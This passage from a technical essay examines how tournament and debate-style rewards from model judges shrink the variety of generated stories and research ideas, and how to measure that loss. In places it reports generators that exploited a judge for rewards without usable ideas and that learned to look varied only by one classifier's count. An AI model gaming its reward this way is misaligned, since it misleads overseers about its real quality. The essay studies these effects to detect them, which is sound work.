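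When a story's opponent comes from the generator's own group, one of the two must lose. Suppose the judge consistently ranks four stories A, B, C and D, and one of them, picked at random, serves as the reference for the rest. A story gets +1 for beating the reference and −1 for losing to it, and the reference gets 0. If D is the reference, the other three all win, and if A is the reference, they all lose. Averaged over the four possible references, the stories get +0.75, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. Writing-Zero's binary signal is therefore coarse in a single update, as Zhang and colleagues object, but over many updates it averages out to an evenly spaced ranking.

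### Seeded knockouts in ArenaRL

Zhang and colleagues designed ArenaRL to rank outputs without comparing every pair. They built it for agents that plan trips and write research reports, and also tested it on general writing.

In each ArenaRL match, the judge reads the prompt, both outputs and the reasoning behind them, and scores each output against a rubric. It then repeats this with the outputs in reverse order, and ArenaRL adds each output's two scores. If the judge gives an extra point to whichever output it reads first, each output gets that point once, so the bias cancels.

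The tournament begins with seeding. The generator writes one output in the group, the "anchor", by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. It samples the others at a temperature such as 0.8, which allows less probable tokens. The judge compares each sampled output with the anchor, and the output's score in that match sets its seed. The anchor's seed comes from its average score over all these matches.

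A single-elimination bracket follows, with the top seed against the bottom seed and so on inward, so that the strongest outputs don't knock each other out early. Outputs that survive longer rank higher, and accumulated scores separate those that go out in the same round. Even an exact tie produces a winner, because the published algorithm advances whichever output it lists second. The final rank, counted from 0 for the champion to $N-1$ for the last of $N$ outputs, becomes a reward:

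$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

GRPO's usual standardization then turns these rewards into advantages.

Seeding a group of $N$ takes $N-1$ matches, and the bracket takes another $N-1$. A group of sixteen therefore needs 30 matches, whereas a round robin, in which each entrant plays every other, needs 120.

On travel planning with groups of eight, seeded elimination performed almost as well as the round robin while using less compute. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model's plan beat one from a strong commercial model, excluding ties. The win rate was 32.5% after training with seeded elimination, 32.9% with the round robin, 30.2% with double elimination and random seeding, and 27.8% with ranking by the anchor matches alone. With groups of sixteen, seeded elimination reached 41.8%, while GRPO with pointwise scores stayed at 16.4%, the same as before reinforcement learning.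 On three writing benchmarks, ArenaRL averaged 80.30 and GRPO 73.60. The gap was slightly larger on the literature and arts part of one benchmark, where ArenaRL scored 75.02 and GRPO 66.84.

These are large gains in judged quality, but the form of the contest may not deserve all the credit. ArenaRL's judge saw the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judge for the GRPO baseline scored only the final answer. The model that judged during training, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two evaluators on the travel and research tasks. (Zhang and colleagues report 73.9% agreement between model and human evaluations, which makes it less likely that the gains are just a matter of pleasing that judge.)

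### A group of four

When four stories are rewarded by rank, they get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 1/2 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.37 gives advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are the same for every group of four, however good the stories are and however little separates them.

The table compares this with what GRPO would do with pointwise scores for the same four stories.

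| Pointwise scores | Advantages, with division | Advantages, without division | Advantages from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 5, 3 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 8.03, 8.02, 8.01, 8.00 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0.015, 0.005, −0.005, −0.015 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 8, 8, 8, 3 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 1.25, 1.25, 1.25, −3.75 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
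| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

When scores are nearly tied, dropping the division makes the update tiny, which is desirable if a hundredth of a point means nothing. Dropping it does not help with ranks, because rank rewards run from 0 to 1 however close the scores are. The undivided advantages would be 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5 in every row.

The third row matters most for variety. It has one bad story and three equally good ones, say a farce, a ghost story and a story about forgiveness. Pointwise scores push the bad story down and raise the other three equally, whereas ranks also push one of the good stories down. These pushes average out over many groups if the order among the good stories is random, but if the judge slightly prefers forgiveness, they accumulate against the farce and the ghost story.

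Relative ranking seems to keep selecting for what the judge prefers after absolute scores have saturated, though this is an inference from the reward formulas, not an experimental finding. Zhang and colleagues state that outputs become more similar as training goes on, but they don't measure diversity under any of their reward schemes.

The formula for the KL-penalized optimum gives an idea of the size of the effect. For strict ranks the standard deviation depends only on the group size:

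$$\text{std}(r) = \sqrt{\frac{N+1}{12(N-1)}}$$

For sixteen outputs this is about 0.31, so a penalty coefficient of 0.04 acts like 0.012. With a single match per story, it acted like 0.02. In the earlier contest among ten templates, forgiveness won 60% of its matches against the others. If the ranking reflects the same preference, the predicted final share of forgiveness rises from 94% to 99.7%, even though the judge and the nominal penalty are unchanged.

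Ranks do cap how much any one output can gain or lose. In a group of eight with win-or-lose rewards, a lone winner gets +2.65 and a lone loser −2.65. With ranks, the best and worst of eight get +1.53 and −1.53. The only surviving farce therefore loses less when it comes last, and gains less when it comes first.

Once every story in a group is a forgiveness story, ranking can't make that template any more common there, but it still gives half the group a positive advantage and half a negative one. The judge's preferences among forgiveness stories then determine which ones are reinforced. If it ranks stories with a window higher, training makes windows more common. Pointwise scores that tied across the group would not favor stories with or without a window.

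Ranks also remove a possible warning sign of lost diversity, because the average rank reward is 1/2 in every group at every step, whether the generator writes ten templates or one. *Tournament-GRPO* points out more generally that a tournament reward curve is not a reliable sign of convergence, because the set of opponents keeps changing.

### What the bracket adds

Seeding against the anchor also affects training when the judge's preferences form a cycle. Suppose the judge prefers the farce to the ghost story, the ghost story to the forgiveness story and the forgiveness story to the farce, and prefers all three to a dull police report. In a round robin, each of the three stories wins two of its three matches. If the win rates serve directly as rewards, the three stories get equal advantages, so the rewards don't push training to drop any of them.

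Suppose the generator's default, and hence the anchor, is a forgiveness story. The ghost story beats it and takes the top seed. If the anchor is seeded second, the farce third and the police report last, the ghost story beats the report, forgiveness beats the farce, and the ghost story wins the final. Training therefore makes ghost stories more common. If they become the default, the same procedure picks the farce, and once farces are the default, it picks forgiveness. The winner is always whatever beats the current default, so the generator may keep cycling through the three instead of settling on a mixture. ArenaRL's experiments don't test for this, but it's a reason to be careful about treating a knockout as an equivalent to a round robin that needs fewer comparisons. Near-equal scores for the quality of travel plans don't establish that the knockout and the round robin preserve the same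 range of outputs.

The anchor also guarantees that one member of a group of sixteen is the greedy text, the generator's most typical output, even if ordinary sampling would rarely produce it. Updates therefore act on that text more often than they would with sampling alone, reinforcing it when it ranks high and discouraging it when it ranks low. This could either reduce or increase variety.

Larger groups also give the judge more chances to compare rare kinds of writing with common ones. If the generator writes a farce 2% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one farce in 15% of cases and a group of sixteen in 28%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of larger groups to wider exploration, and their travel results rose at each step from groups of two to groups of sixteen. But a farce must still win its comparisons to be rewarded. If the judge regularly ranks rare templates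 last, sampling them more often will eliminate them faster.

### Repeated tournaments with several winners

*Tournament-GRPO*, which trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, has no anchor and repeats the tournament instead. The model writes eight reports for each prompt. The procedure shuffles and splits them into small groups, and the judge picks a fixed number of winners from each group. Winners get a point and go on to the next round. After the last round, the tournament starts over with all eight reports, up to eight times in the experiments.

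The points $s_i$ that a report collects across all repeats become a reward by min-max normalization:

$$r_i = \frac{s_i - \min(s)}{\max(s) - \min(s)}$$

The implementation adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The best report gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and a separate reward for correct formatting is added. Unlike rank rewards, these rewards can be unevenly spaced, and reports with equal points get the same reward.

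The paper's case study shows how fine these distinctions can be. The prompt requested a research methodology for a study of poor sanitation in low-cost housing in South Africa. One response scored 3 of a possible 6 points and another scored none, so they got tournament rewards of 1 and 0. Both proposed a mixed-methods study, which combines numerical data with material such as interviews. The winner was better organized and gave more concrete detail about sampling, while the loser was plausible but had some garbled phrasing. The judge's choice seems reasonable. Still, the two proposals had the same basic design, and a difference in execution separated the highest reward from the lowest. A third response with a different design would have earned no extra reward for that difference.

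The number of winners per match offers some control over this. In one version, the judge compares two reports at a time and keeps one, until a single champion remains. In the other, it compares four and keeps two, until two are left. If the judge is perfectly consistent, the best two of eight always survive every round of the four-way version, however the entries are shuffled, so they tie on points and get the same reward. A farce and a forgiveness story could therefore share first place indefinitely, whereas strict ranking would give one of them a higher reward. But the two finalists don't have to differ, and both could be forgiveness stories.

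After two passes through the training data, the best tournament setting scored 55.09 on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports. Exhaustive pairwise comparison scored 50.57, and GDPO, a pointwise method that scores each rubric item separately, scored 50.71. The margin looks less secure given the results for all ten tournament settings at that stage.

| Tournament repeats | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
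|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of two, one winner | 50.20 | 52.96 | 47.81 | 55.04 | 53.84 |
| Groups of four, two winners | 53.14 | 53.64 | 46.04 | 50.32 | 55.09 |

Six of the ten settings beat GDPO. The four-way version scored more than seven points lower with three repeats than with two, for no obvious reason. The setting with the best final score had the lowest score of the ten after the first pass, at 41.17. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the table can't show whether a difference is due to the setting or to chance.

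The main evaluation also used the training judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. As a check, the paper had another judge, Qwen3-30B, re-score checkpoints from the end of the first pass. Four settings of the four-way tournament scored between 38.64 and 43.06, while pairwise comparison scored 35.50 and GDPO 33.53, so the tournament kept its advantage over the other methods. The two tournament settings that the training judge had scored highest, only 0.09 points apart, swapped places. Repeating the evaluation three times gave nearly identical numbers, but this tests the stability of the scoring, not of the training. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-30B replaced the original judge altogether, and the best tournament scored 55.75 against 47.65 for the better of two pointwise versions of GRPO. On a set of professional health questions, pairwise comparison beat three of the four tournament settings.

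No unfamiliar judge scored the 55.09 checkpoint itself. The paper reports no measure of diversity for any checkpoint, so its results don't show whether the four-way version preserves more variety than the two-way one.

Training time may settle the choice for some designers. During the first pass, pointwise training took 11.5 hours on average, exhaustive pairwise comparison took 88.6 hours, and a two-way tournament with three repeats took 67.8 hours. ArenaRL treated the round robin as the best available ranking, while *Tournament-GRPO* found it worse than several schemes that need less compute. Because the unexplained swings are so large, differences of a few points between forms of relative reward deserve little weight.

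### A debate inside the judge

In Kenton and colleagues' work, two trained debaters, Alice and Bob, argued in front of a judge. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) moves the debate inside the judge, which consists of models whose weights stay fixed. A 14-billion-parameter generator reads a research question and proposes a method. Each question comes from a conference paper, with the paper's solution left out.

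Two "analysts" then read the question, the paper's abstract and the generated idea. Each breaks the paper's method into its main parts, checks which appear in the idea, and responds to the other analyst. They ignore datasets and evaluation plans. An "evaluator" reads the exchange and gives a reward of 1 if the idea matches the core of the published method, and 0 otherwise. Salimi and colleagues chose this task for the judge because they consider language models better at detecting similarity than at recognizing novelty.

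In one exchange, the generated idea, like the paper, used normalizing flows, a flexible family of probability models, to estimate how much information two variables share. It left out the paper's theoretical guarantee and its application. The first analyst leaned toward rejection but reversed its position after the second replied that the missing pieces were secondary, and the idea earned a reward of 1.

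The debate is meant to stop false rewards. Generators had exploited earlier versions of the judge, winning rewards without proposing a usable idea. Salimi and colleagues compared versions of the judge on 177 cases labelled by seven experts. A single call to the judge had a precision of 0.85, meaning 85% of the ideas it rewarded were real matches. The debating panel raised precision to 1.00, but recall, the share of real matches that earned a reward, fell from 0.49 to 0.30.

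That perfect score is based on only about 17 rewards. The panel's accuracy of 0.78 on 177 cases implies about 39 errors, all of them missed matches. Since it missed 70% of the real matches, there must have been about 56, of which it rewarded about 17. Even with all 17 correct, the true error rate among rewards could still plausibly be as high as 16%. Salimi and colleagues also refined their prompts on the same 177 cases, so the panel might do worse on new ones.

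The panel's low recall could reduce variety if it more often misses matches that the generator describes in an unusual way, because training will then favour conventional descriptions. If the panel misses matches at random, the generator only learns more slowly. The published figures don't show which is the case.

A bigger constraint is that each question has only one target. A research question usually has several good answers, but any sound alternative to the one in a particular paper gets 0, the same as nonsense. The run also had no KL penalty, so a generator that maximized reward on a training question would propose only ideas that match the target, in whatever wording.

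On a new question the generator can't know the target, so it has to rely on what it learned from similar questions. Suppose that for questions of a certain kind, 30% of papers used normalizing flows, 25% used contrastive learning, and nine other methods had 5% each. With a reward for matching the target, proposing flows earns 0.30 on average and proposing contrastive learning earns 0.25, so the generator does best by always proposing flows and dropping the other ten methods. Supervised fine-tuning on the same papers instead maximizes the probability of the target texts, and the generator does that best by proposing each method as often as the papers used it.

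The pressure is weaker across prompts, because the training set had almost 2,500 questions with different targets and a strict judge makes it hard to win on many of them with one vague, all-purpose proposal. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favour ideas that resemble well-known literature, so the outputs might still drift toward families of methods that were popular at those conferences.

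Their evaluation scores ideas for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, but does not measure variety. On 30 open questions, experts gave the trained model's ideas an average novelty of 3.43 out of 5, against 2.83 for the untrained model. That is encouraging, but the novelty score compares each idea with existing work, so ten copies of one new idea would all score well.

A less direct clue comes from how they chose the ideas to evaluate. The model wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it considered most novel. On questions from one of the two conferences, this raised the novelty score in pairwise comparisons from 4.26 to 5.00, the top of the scale. Picking one would not have helped if the ten ideas were interchangeable, so they must have differed, though they may have differed only in how boldly they presented the same method.

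A designer could loosen this kind of reward by collecting several papers that answer the same question and accepting a match with any of them. The generator could then propose different methods without losing reward, though it would still have no incentive to do so.

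## Measuring whether output has narrowed

The experiments with ArenaRL, Tournament-GRPO and the debating judge measured quality but not variety, although measuring variety can be inexpensive. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee and colleagues paid about $7 per trained model to have GPT-5.2 sort up to 64 solutions to each of 150 mathematics problems by approach. Choosing what to count takes more care than sampling the outputs, because the cheapest measures of variety can rise while templates disappear.

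### Setting up the comparison

An evaluator should fix a set of prompts before the run, keep them out of the training data, and sample the same number of outputs per prompt at every checkpoint. Karouzos and colleagues used 500 writing prompts with 16 stories each. The number of outputs per prompt matters because larger samples turn up more templates. A sample of 16 usually misses a template used in 2% of outputs, but a sample of 64 includes it 73% of the time. A second set of prompts from the training data helps show whether output narrows more on prompts where the judge has given rewards.

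The first checkpoint should be the model just before reinforcement learning. By that point, training the reasoning version of Olmo 3 to imitate two other models had already removed 62% of the base model's average variety in meaning. Anyone who compared only the base model with the finished one could wrongly blame the reward for that loss.

Temperature and related sampling settings must also match. Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model at its recommended settings and again at the settings they used for every other model. On writing prompts, the switch alone lowered an index of distinct word sequences by about a third. It also lowered the Vendi score, which estimates how many outputs are effectively different, by 12%.

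Training may also change the length of a model's texts, which affects most measures of variety. Karouzos and colleagues argue that length does not explain their results, since two tasks with answers of about 140 words had very different levels of variety. But comparing two tasks doesn't show what happens when answers to the same prompt get longer. It is safer to request a fixed length or compare only outputs of similar length. If the model reasons before it writes, the evaluator should measure only the final text.

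The uncertainty should be estimated from variation between prompts. Sixteen stories form 120 pairs, but the pairs share stories, so treating them as 120 independent observations makes the result look too precise. One can instead redraw the prompts at random with replacement a thousand times, recalculate the change between checkpoints each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

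That interval covers a single training run, and a run with another random seed may give a different result. In Lee and colleagues' first runs, a method that rewards varied equations ended with 1.88 approaches per sixteen correct solutions, against 1.79 for plain GRPO. Over three runs of each, the averages were 1.75 and 1.71, with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.09, so the advantage could easily be chance. The fall from the untrained model's 2.30 was much larger than the spread between runs.

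### What the common measures count

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measures variety in wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or word pieces. If a batch of outputs contains $T$ n-grams, $U$ of them different, and the model's vocabulary has $V$ entries, then

$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right]}$$

Karouzos and colleagues average EAD over $n$ from 1 to 5. The denominator is the expected number of different items in $T$ random draws from the vocabulary. Longer texts repeat themselves more, and the denominator corrects for this, but the correction is weak when the vocabulary is large. For example, sixteen stories of 900 tokens have 14,400 tokens in total. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the denominator is about 13,400, so the score is only 7% higher than the uncorrected ratio $U/T$. EAD also does not detect templates. If every story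 is about the old woman at the window, changing her name, the town and the weather each time raises the score.

Mean pairwise embedding distance measures variety in meaning. An embedding model turns each output into a vector. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the vectors of outputs $i$ and $j$, and the batch contains $P$ pairs, the average distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos\theta_{ij}\right)$$

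A value near 0 means the outputs have nearly the same meaning. But embeddings depend heavily on topic, so a farce and a ghost story about the same late letter can have similar vectors. Many embedding models also cut off long inputs, so stories that differ only after that point get the same vector.

Natural language inference (NLI) diversity measures how much outputs contradict rather than entail one another. A classifier estimates the probabilities that one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The similarity $s_{ij}$ of two outputs is the probability of entailment minus that of contradiction, averaged over both directions. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity. Outputs that entail one another score near 0, unrelated ones near 1, and contradictory ones above 1.

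NLI diversity is useful for arguments, where a contradiction may mean that the model takes both sides, though Karouzos and colleagues caution that it may also mean the model is incoherent. The measure suits stories less well. Because the classifiers learn from single sentences, Karouzos and colleagues compare the first sentence of one output with the first of the other, then the second with the second, and so on. Two stories of forgiveness with the same plot contradict each other if it is raining in one and sunny in the other, while a farce and a ghost story may just be unrelated, so the pair with the same plot gets the higher diversity score. On Olmo 3's stories, NLI diversity barely changed while embedding distance fell by more than half.

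### The Vendi score, with sixteen stories

Friedman and Dieng introduced the Vendi score in *The Vendi Score* (2022), borrowing from ecology, where researchers express diversity as an effective number of species. One first builds a matrix of the similarities between all $n$ outputs, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides it by $n$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities in an entropy:

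$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 when all outputs are identical and $n$ when they have nothing in common.

Suppose sixteen stories form two clusters, where stories in the same cluster are identical and stories in different clusters have a similarity of 0. The non-zero eigenvalues are each cluster's share of the stories. With eight stories in each cluster, the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, and the Vendi score is 2. With fourteen in one and two in the other, they are 0.875 and 0.125, and the score is about 1.46. The mean pairwise distance is the fraction of the 120 pairs that cross between clusters, since those pairs have a distance of 1 and all others 0. The even split has $8 \times 8 = 64$ crossing pairs, for a mean distance of about 0.53, and the uneven split has $14 \times 2 = 28$, for a mean of about 0.23.

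Real stories are less neatly separated. The lower rows of the table use an assumed similarity of 0.6 between stories in different clusters, because they share a prompt, or 0.8 between any two stories when all sixteen follow one template.

| Sixteen stories | Mean distance | Vendi score | Vendi score, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated clusters, 8 and 8 | 0.53 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Two unrelated clusters, 14 and 2 | 0.23 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
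| Two clusters with similarity 0.6, 8 and 8 | 0.21 | 1.65 | 1.47 |
| Two clusters with similarity 0.6, 14 and 2 | 0.09 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| One template, similarity 0.8 between any two | 0.20 | 2.69 | 1.51 |

The single template gets the highest Vendi score in the table because many small differences between its stories add up. A Vendi score of 2.7 therefore doesn't mean that a generator has two or three plots. On writing prompts, the finished Olmo 3 models had an average Vendi score of about 2.6 and a mean distance of about 0.20. These values are close to the single-template row, though other arrangements could give the same two numbers.

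The last column uses the order-2 variant from *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), which extends the score to other Hill numbers, a family of diversity indices from ecology. This variant replaces the entropy formula with $1/\sum_i \lambda_i^2$ and gives less weight to small eigenvalues, so it inflates the single template's score much less. It also gives less weight to rare clusters, as the 14-and-2 row shows, so it may be slow to change when a rare template disappears.

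If the Vendi score and mean distance use the same embeddings, agreement between them is weak confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues point out. Computing the Vendi score takes negligible time for sixteen stories. For $n$ outputs, the time grows with $n^3$, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), so pooling all 8,000 stories from 500 prompts into one matrix would take far longer.

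### Different wording, same approach

Lee and colleagues tested whether such measures can detect different ways of solving a mathematics problem. They counted two correct solutions as different approaches if the solutions differed meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint, such as coordinate geometry instead of classical geometry. In one of their examples, two solutions use the discriminant of a quadratic but differ in their algebra, and a third uses another method in similar notation. Standard measures rated the two discriminant solutions as less similar than the pair that used different methods.

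The distance between two texts can be a poor measure of whether solutions differ in approach, partly because correct solutions restate the problem and format the answer in the same way whatever their approach. In the median problem, 61% of the words overlapped. Rewording also adds distance without changing the approach. Small edits, such as writing $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$, put solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

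The measures still did well at telling one approach from two. They did much worse at telling two from three or three from four, so a surface measure may detect a complete collapse but miss the loss of one template among several.

Training can widen this gap. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a generator for varied wording, its measured textual variety rose between steps 25 and 100, but 80.6% of the gain came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach. Over the whole run, the number of approaches per sixteen correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.52.

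All of this evidence comes from mathematics. Stories written for the same prompt also share material (every story about the late letter includes a letter), but probably less than solutions to the same equation, so surface measures may work better on stories. An evaluator can test this by checking the measures against labelled templates.

### Building and checking a template classifier

People should write the first set of labels. A few readers go through several hundred outputs from all checkpoints, shuffled and with the checkpoint hidden, and define the structures that recur, such as "an old person learns of a past wrong and forgives it". Because this label doesn't mention the subject of any particular prompt, it can also be used to measure diversity across prompts. To do this, the evaluator takes one output per prompt and calculates the share with the most common label. The list needs an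 "other" category, and if that category grows during training, readers should check it for new templates.

A language model can then apply the definitions to thousands of outputs. In Lee and colleagues' early trials, the model split solutions into too many groups, for instance by separating those that differed only in notation. In their final instructions, they listed differences to ignore, told the model to merge groups when in doubt, and had it review every pair of groups before answering. They refined the instructions on one set of examples and tested them on another. For stories, the differences to ignore would include names, places and weather.

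The classifier can't be much more reliable than the distinction it applies, so the evaluator needs to know how often people agree on that distinction. Lee and colleagues collected two independent judgments on each of 80 pairs of solutions, and the two judgments agreed on 80% of the pairs. Half the pairs had been chosen as matches, so guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. Agreement was 91% for algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability, which suggests testing each genre separately. GPT-5.2 matched the final human labels on 85% of pairs. Two of its twelve errors were on the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed, and the other ten were on the 16 disputed pairs.

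The test pairs should include outputs from both early and late checkpoints. If the classifier misses differences more often in polished late stories, it will show narrowing that didn't happen. Repeating the labelling with a second model is also a useful check. When Lee and colleagues repeated their count with Claude Sonnet 5, every trained model still used fewer approaches than the untrained one. But the training method that ranked first for variety under GPT-5.2 ranked last under Claude, so small differences between methods are not very reliable.

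The model that labels templates should not be the training judge. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues rewarded a generator for producing solutions that a Qwen model classified as different approaches. The generator learned to write solutions that were different mainly by Qwen's classification. The number of approaches fell 18% during training by Qwen's count, but 38% by GPT-5.2's.

The danger is smaller when the judge rewards only quality, because making stories look varied then earns the generator no extra reward. Still, a judge that mistakes a change of setting for a new plot will probably make the same mistake when it assigns labels. A labelling model from another developer is less likely to make that mistake.

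Labels still have to become a number. Counting the templates in a sample gives a template that appears once as much weight as one that appears sixty times. Lee and colleagues instead estimate how many would appear in a smaller batch. If $M$ labelled outputs include $n_i$ from template $i$, the expected number of templates in a random $N$ of them is

$$\sum_i \left[1 - \binom{M-n_i}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}\right]$$

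If 64 stories use four templates, with counts of 40, 16, 6 and 2, a batch of sixteen contains 3.3 templates on average. If the counts are 61, 1, 1 and 1, it contains 1.75. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay that proposes tests for creative models, suggests another use for counts of unique items. They can be used to estimate how many exist in total, including those the sample missed, as ecologists do with species.

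### Lost failures and lost alternatives

Measuring diversity among acceptable outputs, as well as among all outputs, helps to show whether a generator is producing fewer failures or fewer kinds of good output. If diversity falls by 0.30 among all outputs but by 0.06 among acceptable ones, most of the drop probably came from producing fewer failures.

Filtering leaves different numbers of outputs at different checkpoints. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model gave about 8.5 correct answers out of sixteen, and the finished models about fifteen. Vendi scores and template counts tend to rise with sample size, so the finished models look more varied than they would if the samples were equal. To correct for this, evaluators can draw the same number of acceptable outputs at random from each checkpoint and average the results over many draws.

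A prompt with only one acceptable story also drops out of the average, because it has no pairs to compare. If more prompts qualify after training, the averages before and after training cover different prompts. Lee and colleagues avoided this by keeping only problems for which all their 3-billion-parameter checkpoints had produced at least sixteen correct solutions. But this excludes hard problems, where training may have changed the most.

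For stories, someone must decide which outputs are acceptable, and that choice can determine how much narrowing is measured. Suppose that before training a generator writes six stories about forgiveness, five farces and five ghost stories, all competent, and that after training all sixteen of its stories are about forgiveness. If readers accept every story, the effective number of templates, calculated from each template's share of the accepted stories as in the Vendi score, falls from 3.0 to 1. If the training judge decides instead, and accepts only the six forgiveness stories and one farce from before training, the effective number falls from 1.5 to 1, and the measurement misses most of the loss.

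Setting a low quality bar reduces the problem. For rough estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago, *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* proposes discarding only answers that are wrong by more than a factor of a hundred and measuring the spread of the rest. For stories, the evaluator could reject only those that ignore the prompt, stop partway or make no sense. Readers with very different tastes can agree on most such cases. The evaluator can also repeat the calculation with a stricter bar. If narrowing appears only with the low bar, the lost stories were probably either weaker or undervalued by the stricter standard, and someone should read them to find out which.

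### Three curves on one chart

The most useful single chart plots three quantities against training steps: the win rate with the training judge, the win rate with a judge not used in training, and diversity among acceptable outputs. Both judges should compare each checkpoint's outputs with the same stored opponents, such as stories from the model before reinforcement learning, and should see each pair in both orders. Rank rewards from the run can't replace the training judge's win rate, because they always average 1/2.

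| Training judge's win rate | Other judge's win rate | Diversity | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady | Improvement without narrowing |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Better stories from a smaller range |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Steady | Reward hacking in several different ways |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Falls | Convergence on something that mainly the training judge likes |
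| Flat | Flat | Falls | Narrowing with no gain in quality |
| Flat | Flat | Steady | Little learning so far, or a judge that can't tell the outputs apart |

Changes in the number of approaches matter more than the number itself, because two models counting them can disagree even before training begins. For Lee and colleagues' untrained model, GPT-5.2 counted 2.30 approaches per sixteen solutions and Qwen counted 2.03.

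When win rates rise with both judges and diversity falls, the quality gain may be real, or the judges may share a bias. For example, language models from different developers can all favor consoling endings. A few hundred human comparisons of outputs from early and late in the run would help show which explanation is right. Whether the loss of diversity is acceptable then depends on what the generator is used for.

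When diversity looks steady but the second judge finds no improvement, the diversity metric is the first thing to check. The outputs may all follow one template and vary only in surface details that EAD or embedding distance counts as diversity. If so, the run belongs one row lower.

Late in a run, the win rate can stay flat while diversity falls, because the generator already beats nearly all the stored opponents. A contest among its own outputs can still reward small differences and keep removing templates. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a comparable case from a study of AI agents in production, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell 6.5-fold.

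The chart can also help to choose a checkpoint. If the second judge's win rate levels off at step 400 but diversity keeps falling until step 1,000, the step-400 model is probably the better one to keep, even though the training judge rates the later one higher.

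## Narrowing observed in stories, summaries and debate arguments

Most measurements of lost variety come from models tuned on preferences. In preference tuning, people or other models pick the better of two texts, and training makes texts like the winner more probable. This is similar to training a model to win before a fixed judge, but how similar depends on the study. The stage of training where most of the variety disappears also differs between studies.

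### Summaries and a learned reward

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran one of the earliest careful tests in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Reddit posts and their summaries, then trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons in which hired annotators had chosen the better of two summaries. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the generator to raise its score from the reward model, with a KL penalty of weight 0.05 for moving away from the fine-tuned version. The reward model scored one summary at a time, much like a fixed pointwise judge.

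Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts and measured variety in wording, meaning and logical relation. Reinforcement learning substantially reduced the variety among summaries of the same post. On some measures it also made summaries of different posts more alike, though to a lesser extent. The model trained with reinforcement learning wrote better summaries according to GPT-4, both of Reddit posts and of news articles, which it had not seen in training. Because the two models compared differed only in the reinforcement learning stage, this study ties the loss of variety to that stage more directly than most later studies do.

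The formula for the KL-penalized optimum may explain why the penalty didn't prevent the loss of diversity. Reward models trained on comparisons usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, so a summary that annotators would prefer 60% of the time scores $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, more than its rival. Dividing by $\beta = 0.05$ gives an exponent of 8.1, so at the optimum the preferred summary's relative probability is multiplied by about 3,300. In the ten-template contest, where the reward was the raw win rate, the same preference and the same $\beta$ gave a factor of only 7.4. A value of $\beta$ that preserves variety under one kind of reward can therefore fail to do so under another. Kirk and colleagues chose 0.05 because it balanced quality against over-optimization of the reward model, not to preserve variety.

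Later researchers disagreed about which stage of training reduces diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) followed a series of models through each tuning step and found that supervised and reward-based tuning had different effects on the spread of next-token predictions and on the variety of whole outputs. Karouzos and colleagues list other studies that attribute narrowing in stories to preference tuning and narrowing in reasoning to supervised tuning. They suspected that the training data mattered as much as the method, and used Olmo 3 to check.

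### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 released its training data and checkpoints from every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these 7-billion-parameter checkpoints, the base model and twelve from three lines of development, on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, code and contested questions, with 16 outputs per prompt.

The Think line, which reasons before it answers, first learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. It then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses stored pairs of answers and needs no judge during training. The last stage was a variant of GRPO with checkable rewards and no KL penalty.

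The Instruct line, which answers directly, started from Think's imitation checkpoint and went through the same three kinds of training. Its 2.2 million imitation examples came from a wider range of sources, and a GPT model judged some of its preference pairs. The six RL-Zero models skipped imitation and preference tuning and were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

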